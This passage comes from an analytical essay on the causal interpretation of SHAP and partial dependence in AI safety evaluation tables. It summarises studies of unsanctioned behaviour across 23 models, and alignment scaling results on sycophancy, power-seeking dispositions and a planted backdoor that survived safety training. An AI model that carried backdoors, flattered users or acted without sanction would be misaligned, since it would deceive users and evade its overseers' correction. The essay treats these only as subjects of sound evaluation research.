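The prior can strongly affect the estimates when there are few groups. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. The prior made it almost certain that the standard deviation between such domains was below 0.2. This hardly affected the two domain scores because there were thousands of answers. But in a table with a handful of developers and a few models each, a similar prior would pull the developers' estimates much too close together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior to see whether it implies sensible results. The analyst should also refit the model with a wider prior.

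Two of their other recommendations need care in small samples. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's, but a model with only five test results may have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other model's. They also argue that hierarchical models need no correction for multiple comparisons. Partial pooling reduces false alarms, but only for the effects the analyst pools. Järviniemi and colleagues used HiBayES with an uninformative prior, which does little to pull the effects of their 12 features towards zero.

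Their study is still a good example of when a structured model works better than SHAP. They randomized each scenario's features independently and collected 628,653 responses. An additive logistic regression then estimates the effect of each change in the scenario, with an uncertainty interval. SHAP values would add little unless there were important interactions. The analyst could check for these by testing whether boosted trees predict held-out responses clearly better than the regression.

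Even with many responses, the models were hard to compare. Järviniemi and colleagues divided the 23 models into four groups by capability, but the weakest group included all three Llama models and the strongest contained only Claude and OpenAI models, so a trend across the groups could reflect differences between developers. For instance, adding irrelevant material to a scenario increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. The team concluded that this effect varies by family rather than by capability, and called its comparisons between models inconclusive.

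A surrogate with SHAP is most useful when the table has many independent rows, the analyst doesn't know which features interact, and an additive model predicts clearly worse on held-out families. Thousands of test prompts can meet these conditions if the features describe the prompts. A few dozen models rarely do, and the analyst then needs to test any pattern found with SHAP on models that weren't in the table.

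## When does an attribution describe a causal effect?

An attribution, such as a SHAP value or a step in a partial dependence curve, describes how a surrogate uses a feature to predict the outcome. A causal effect is the amount by which the outcome would change if someone changed the feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that trusted the model and sent them home would have put them in danger.

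An evaluation table could have the same problem. Suppose developers give extra safety tuning to any model that behaves badly in early tests. Bad early results may then correlate with low harmful compliance in the finished models, and a surrogate with no column for the extra tuning would predict less harmful compliance from results that are actually a warning sign.

A causal question must also specify exactly what changes. A developer who doubles a model's parameters can keep the amount of training text the same, which doubles the training compute, or keep the compute the same, which halves the text. These changes may affect safety differently, and a column called "size" doesn't distinguish them.

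### Confounders, mediators and missing models

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. Several graphs can fit the same data, so analysts draw the graph mainly from what they know about how developers build models.

A developer's budget is a confounder if it pays for both larger models and more careful tuning. Large models would then comply with fewer harmful requests even if size had no effect. Tuning is a mediator if size leads to tuning, for example because a company requires safety tuning for every model above 30 billion parameters. The fall in compliance due to tuning is then part of the effect of size.

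Selection effects come from models that are missing from the table. Suppose developers train 100 models, of which 25 are capable and safe, 25 capable and unsafe, 25 weak and safe, and 25 weak and unsafe, so ability and safety are unrelated. Nobody releases the weak and unsafe ones. Among the released models, all the weak ones are safe but only half of the capable ones are, so ability seems to reduce safety. Partial dependence and SHAP will reproduce this pattern because they use only the released models.

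### When partial dependence is a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects, the back-door adjustment:

E[Y | do(X = v)] = Σ_c E[Y | X = v, C = c] × P(C = c)

The left side is the average outcome if someone sets feature X to v for every model. The right side takes the average outcome for models with X = v and other features c, and weights it by how common c is in the whole table. A good surrogate predicts the average outcome for given v and c, so the right side is the surrogate's partial dependence.

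The two sides are equal if the other features C meet two conditions:

1. X doesn't cause any of them, directly or indirectly.
2. They block every back-door path, meaning every connection between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing *into* X.

A back-door path usually runs through a common cause, and holding a variable on the path fixed usually blocks it. The table also needs enough models with each value of X at each c, or the surrogate has to extrapolate.

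In the lopsided table of 40 invented models, partial dependence gives −0.15 for the change from small to large, while the raw averages differ by −0.43. If the developer's budget drives both size and tuning, a back-door path runs from size through budget and tuning to harmful compliance. Adjusting for tuning blocks this path, so the causal effect of size is −0.15. If size itself leads developers to tune, tuning breaks the first condition. There is then no back-door path to block, and the total effect of size is −0.43. The data and the surrogate are identical in both cases, so the evaluator can't determine from the table which number to report.

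The partial dependence of −0.35 for tuning is the causal effect in both graphs, because adjusting for size blocks the back-door path and tuning doesn't cause size. In general, partial dependence is safest to interpret as a causal effect for features that developers or evaluators decide late, such as safety tuning or the prompt template, because the other columns are less likely to be effects of those features.

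When size does lead to tuning, −0.15 is still a direct effect of size. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows a natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing one feature while the others keep their present values. The paper also proposes a total dependence plot, which lets the other features respond to the change. That plot would show −0.43 for size, but the analyst would have to model how tuning responds to size. A developer with a fixed tuning policy needs the direct effect for its own kind of model (+0.10 without tuning, −0.40 with it), while a regulator who expects developers to keep tuning their larger models needs the total effect.

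Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In data on 506 areas around Boston, Zhao and Hastie found that houses further from the main employment centres cost more. But the individual curves from a random forest fell with distance, mostly very close to the centres. They suggest that people pay more for a short commute when everything else is equal, but that central areas have drawbacks such as crime.

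### When adjustment makes things worse

Adding every available column to the surrogate can hide a real effect, because some columns may be mediators and the surrogate would hold them fixed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either one AI agent or a team of nine build software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Catching more cases meant spending more on treatment, and the safety score was the share of cases caught. Across five Claude models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. The gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers added three columns to their regression, which recorded whether any agent tested the whole system, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it.

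Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, because agents in teams were less likely to take responsibility for the system as a whole. An analyst who fitted a surrogate with columns for those behaviours might conclude that working in a team hardly matters. The researchers assigned the agents to work alone or in teams, so the 24-point gap is good evidence of a causal effect. The 84% is less certain, since they didn't assign the behaviours, and something else about a run could affect both the testing and the score. On a second task, recommending news articles, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

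Benchmark scores cause a similar problem in tables of models. If one column holds a general-knowledge score, the partial dependence for size keeps that score fixed as size increases, whereas developers expect a larger model to know more.

Adjustment can also create a false association. Suppose well-funded developers of large models tune all of them, while developers of small models tune only those that behaved badly in early tests. The small models that get tuned are then unusually risky to begin with, so comparing models with the same tuning status makes large models look safer than size alone would make them. Tuning is a collider here, a variable affected by two others, in this case size and early behavior. Holding it fixed creates an association between them. An evaluator who suspects this also needs a column for the early test results.

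Variables missing from the data are probably the most common problem. If every large model and no small one had filtered training data, and filtering lowered harmful compliance by 0.10, the effect of size itself would be −0.05 instead of −0.15. Zhao and Hastie therefore say that partial dependence plots can suggest causal hypotheses but shouldn't replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

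### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build the graph into the value function. They treat each known feature as if someone had set it, so its effects respond but its causes don't:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

A large, tuned model in the lopsided table has a predicted rate of 0.10, compared with an average of 0.375. If size affects tuning, setting size to "large" leads to 90% of models being tuned, and the expected rate is 0.16. If budget affects both size and tuning, setting size doesn't change tuning, so half the models remain untuned and the expected rate is 0.40. Setting tuning doesn't change size in either graph, so the expected rate is 0.30 in both.

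In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) proposed filling in the unknown features with the conditional rule but averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom and keeps the other three.

| Method | Assumed reason for the correlation | Share of size | Share of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Budget drives both | −0.0875 | −0.1875 |
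| Causal | Size leads to tuning | −0.2075 | −0.0675 |
| Asymmetric | Budget drives both | −0.1275 | −0.1475 |
| Asymmetric | Size leads to tuning | −0.2150 | −0.0600 |

When size and tuning share a common cause, the causal values equal the marginal ones. When size leads to tuning, size's causal share splits into a direct part of −0.0875 and an indirect part of −0.12 through tuning. Asymmetric values can't represent a common cause. Because neither feature comes first, the asymmetric values reduce to the ordinary conditional values, which give size credit that belongs to tuning.

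Heskes and colleagues point out another weakness of asymmetric values, which can change when the analyst adds an arrow with no effect. In the balanced table, size and tuning are unrelated, and size's ordinary share for a large, tuned model is −0.1375. Declaring that size comes before tuning changes the asymmetric share to −0.075 but leaves the causal share unchanged.

Ordering the features can still be useful. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the later features. Similarly, an early decision in an evaluation table, such as the choice of base model, could look unimportant under ordinary Shapley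 values because it predicts later features.

Neither method needs a complete causal graph. An analyst using the software described in *shapr* puts the features into ordered groups and, for causal values, states whether the correlations within each group come from a common cause or from the features influencing each other. The analyst also has to estimate how the features vary together, which is hard with 40 rows.

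The order can mislead if some features are effects of the outcome, such as a count of user complaints about harmful answers. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that asymmetric Shapley values then treat mediators differently than they do when the features are causes.

Both methods also explain the surrogate's prediction, not the real outcome. If the table has no column for data filtering, size gets the credit for it whichever graph the analyst draws. The values are also still shares of credit, which can differ from the effect of changing a feature. When size leads to tuning, the causal share of size for a large untuned model is −0.0825, although making that model small without tuning it would lower its rate by 0.10.

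### Comparing models with the same base

Many public models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, and the base affects nearly every score. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a confounder in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They identified the base of 3,360 of the 4,576 models on a six-benchmark leaderboard and concentrated on the most common bases. Their causal analysis uses more than 1,500 models.

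Researchers in one study assumed, without using SHAP, that a few hidden abilities determine all the scores, and looked for an order in which the abilities affect each other. Within each group of models that share a base model, they separated the scores into independent sources of variation. They then searched for an order that worked for several groups at once, since differences between groups help rule out wrong orders.

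The best-fitting structure links three abilities. General problem-solving affects instruction following, and both affect advanced mathematics. The structure fitted four base models well (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5). Jin and colleagues limit their causal conclusions to those four, because the fitted relationships sometimes worked poorly for others.

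They also fine-tuned models on IFEval, the leaderboard's test of instruction following, to see whether mathematics would improve as the graph predicts.

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B (outside the graph) | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

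Jin and colleagues say the improvement in mathematics supports the graph. The support seems weak, since the two Qwen models gained only 3 to 5 points and Llama gained nothing. Published instruction-tuned versions improved more, with Qwen2.5-14B rising to 55%. But their developers may have trained them on mathematics too. Such mixed training is also a problem for the main analysis, which assumes that each independent source of variation directly affects only one ability.

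For safety evaluators, the most useful part is probably the comparison between models with the same base. It controls for everything those models share, including data that the developer never described. It can't estimate the effect of the base model's size or training data, because those don't vary within a group.

### Controlled size sweeps

Researchers can learn how a model's size matters by applying the same procedure to models of several sizes from one family. Canale (2026) did this for several risks in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and preregistered the main analyses. Canale modeled the computing power needed to reduce a risk to a fixed target as a × N^α, where N is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, the computing power needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

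The first analysis used public data on Pythia models, which were trained on the same text in the same order at every size. Other researchers had trained them as text classifiers and then hardened them against adversarial attacks. For the other analyses, Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

| Risk | Sizes | Exponent | 95% interval, adjusted for multiple tests | Compute for a model 10 times as large |
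|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | 8 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |
| False answers | 7 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 7 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's views) | 7 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 5 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 10 times |

Canale concluded that effort grows more slowly than size only if the whole interval lay below 0.9. The first three risks meet this requirement, and the other two are undetermined. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Safety training that didn't include the phrase failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

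The sycophancy results show how much depends on the choice of outcome. Before any correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. SHAP applied to those scores would mark size as harmful. Yet the larger models didn't clearly need more training examples to correct the problem. (An exponent of 0.89 in compute means about −0.11 in examples, because each example costs more in a larger model.)

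Repeated runs also removed an apparent threshold. The first 72-billion-parameter model needed far more sycophancy training than the 32-billion one, but two more runs with different random seeds needed only 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

These sweeps are better evidence about size than a table of unrelated models, but other things vary in them too. Qwen's developers changed the architecture and some training settings between sizes. In the Pythia data, the four smallest models each had 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest had 5. For those four alone, the exponent is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

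The exponent for false answers is also low largely because larger models started closer to the target. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (recalculated for comparability) to 0.57. For both false answers and dispositions, the effort grew faster among the larger models, and the estimated slope at 72 billion parameters was close to 1. A second family, Qwen3, gave exponents below 1 for both risks, though the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. I wouldn't use any of these exponents to predict the effort needed to correct a model larger than those tested.

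### SHAP against direct intervention

Researchers can rarely check a whole ranking of features by changing each feature in turn, but they can do so inside a small language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Their features are patterns of activity inside the network, not properties of whole systems, so the study is only indirect evidence about evaluation results. But its design resembles the analysis of an evaluation table, because they explained a surrogate and then intervened on the process it approximates.

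The surrogates were two probes, simple models that use the internal features to predict whether a film review is positive. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP values for the probes, then raised the activity of each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful".

Features with larger SHAP values tended to have larger effects, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the non-linear one. SHAP values didn't predict the direction of the effects, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. The linear probe's weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

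On the non-linear probe, SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed far more with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies a cause. The same is true of agreement between surrogates fitted to the same 40 models.

In another test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP scored a feature whose activity had changed higher than one whose activity hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, close to guessing.

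The study covers one old model, one layer and one task, and its measure of effects is noisy. The preference for "wonderful" moved in the expected direction in only 70 to 77% of the edited pairs, which would weaken any correlation. The probes were also right only about three quarters of the time, so some of the mismatch may come from them rather than from SHAP. An evaluator with an imperfect surrogate would face both sources of error.

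### Choosing experiments with attributions

Training a model to test one feature is expensive, so evaluators need a way to choose which features to test. Attributions can help if they rank features with large effects near the top more often than chance would, even if they don't equal the causal effects. For example, Liu and colleagues used their surrogate to choose code share as a feature to test in new training runs, and its effect was in the predicted direction.

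Even the weak correlations in GPT-2 would be useful for choosing which features to test when each experiment takes weeks of computing. If SHAP values and true effects follow a roughly normal pattern with a rank correlation of 0.27, a feature in the top tenth by SHAP has about a 21% chance of being in the top tenth by effect, roughly double the 10% chance for a feature picked at random.

But by the same calculation, the ranking misses about four fifths of the strongest features. Evaluators don't notice these misses because they don't run the experiments that would reveal them. For example, the surrogate with a single split on tuning gives size no credit in the lopsided table. An evaluator who used it to plan experiments would never test size, although size affects both tuned and untuned models.

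The errors may also be worse than random, because mediators and effects of the outcome often predict it better than its causes do and so tend to rank above them. Release date can also rank high, though no developer can change it on its own. A wrong sign can spoil the design of an experiment if the evaluator infers from SHAP that increases in a feature help and therefore tests only increases.

Attributions seem worth using to choose among expensive experiments, provided the evaluator first draws a causal graph and removes columns that the feature of interest affects. The experiment should test changes in both directions, and in both tuned and untuned models if an interaction is plausible. It should also include a few randomly chosen features from the bottom of the ranking. If those matter as much as the top ones, the ranking was no help. For prompt templates and other test settings, a new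 experiment often costs no more than the analysis, so the evaluator can skip the ranking and vary the settings at random.
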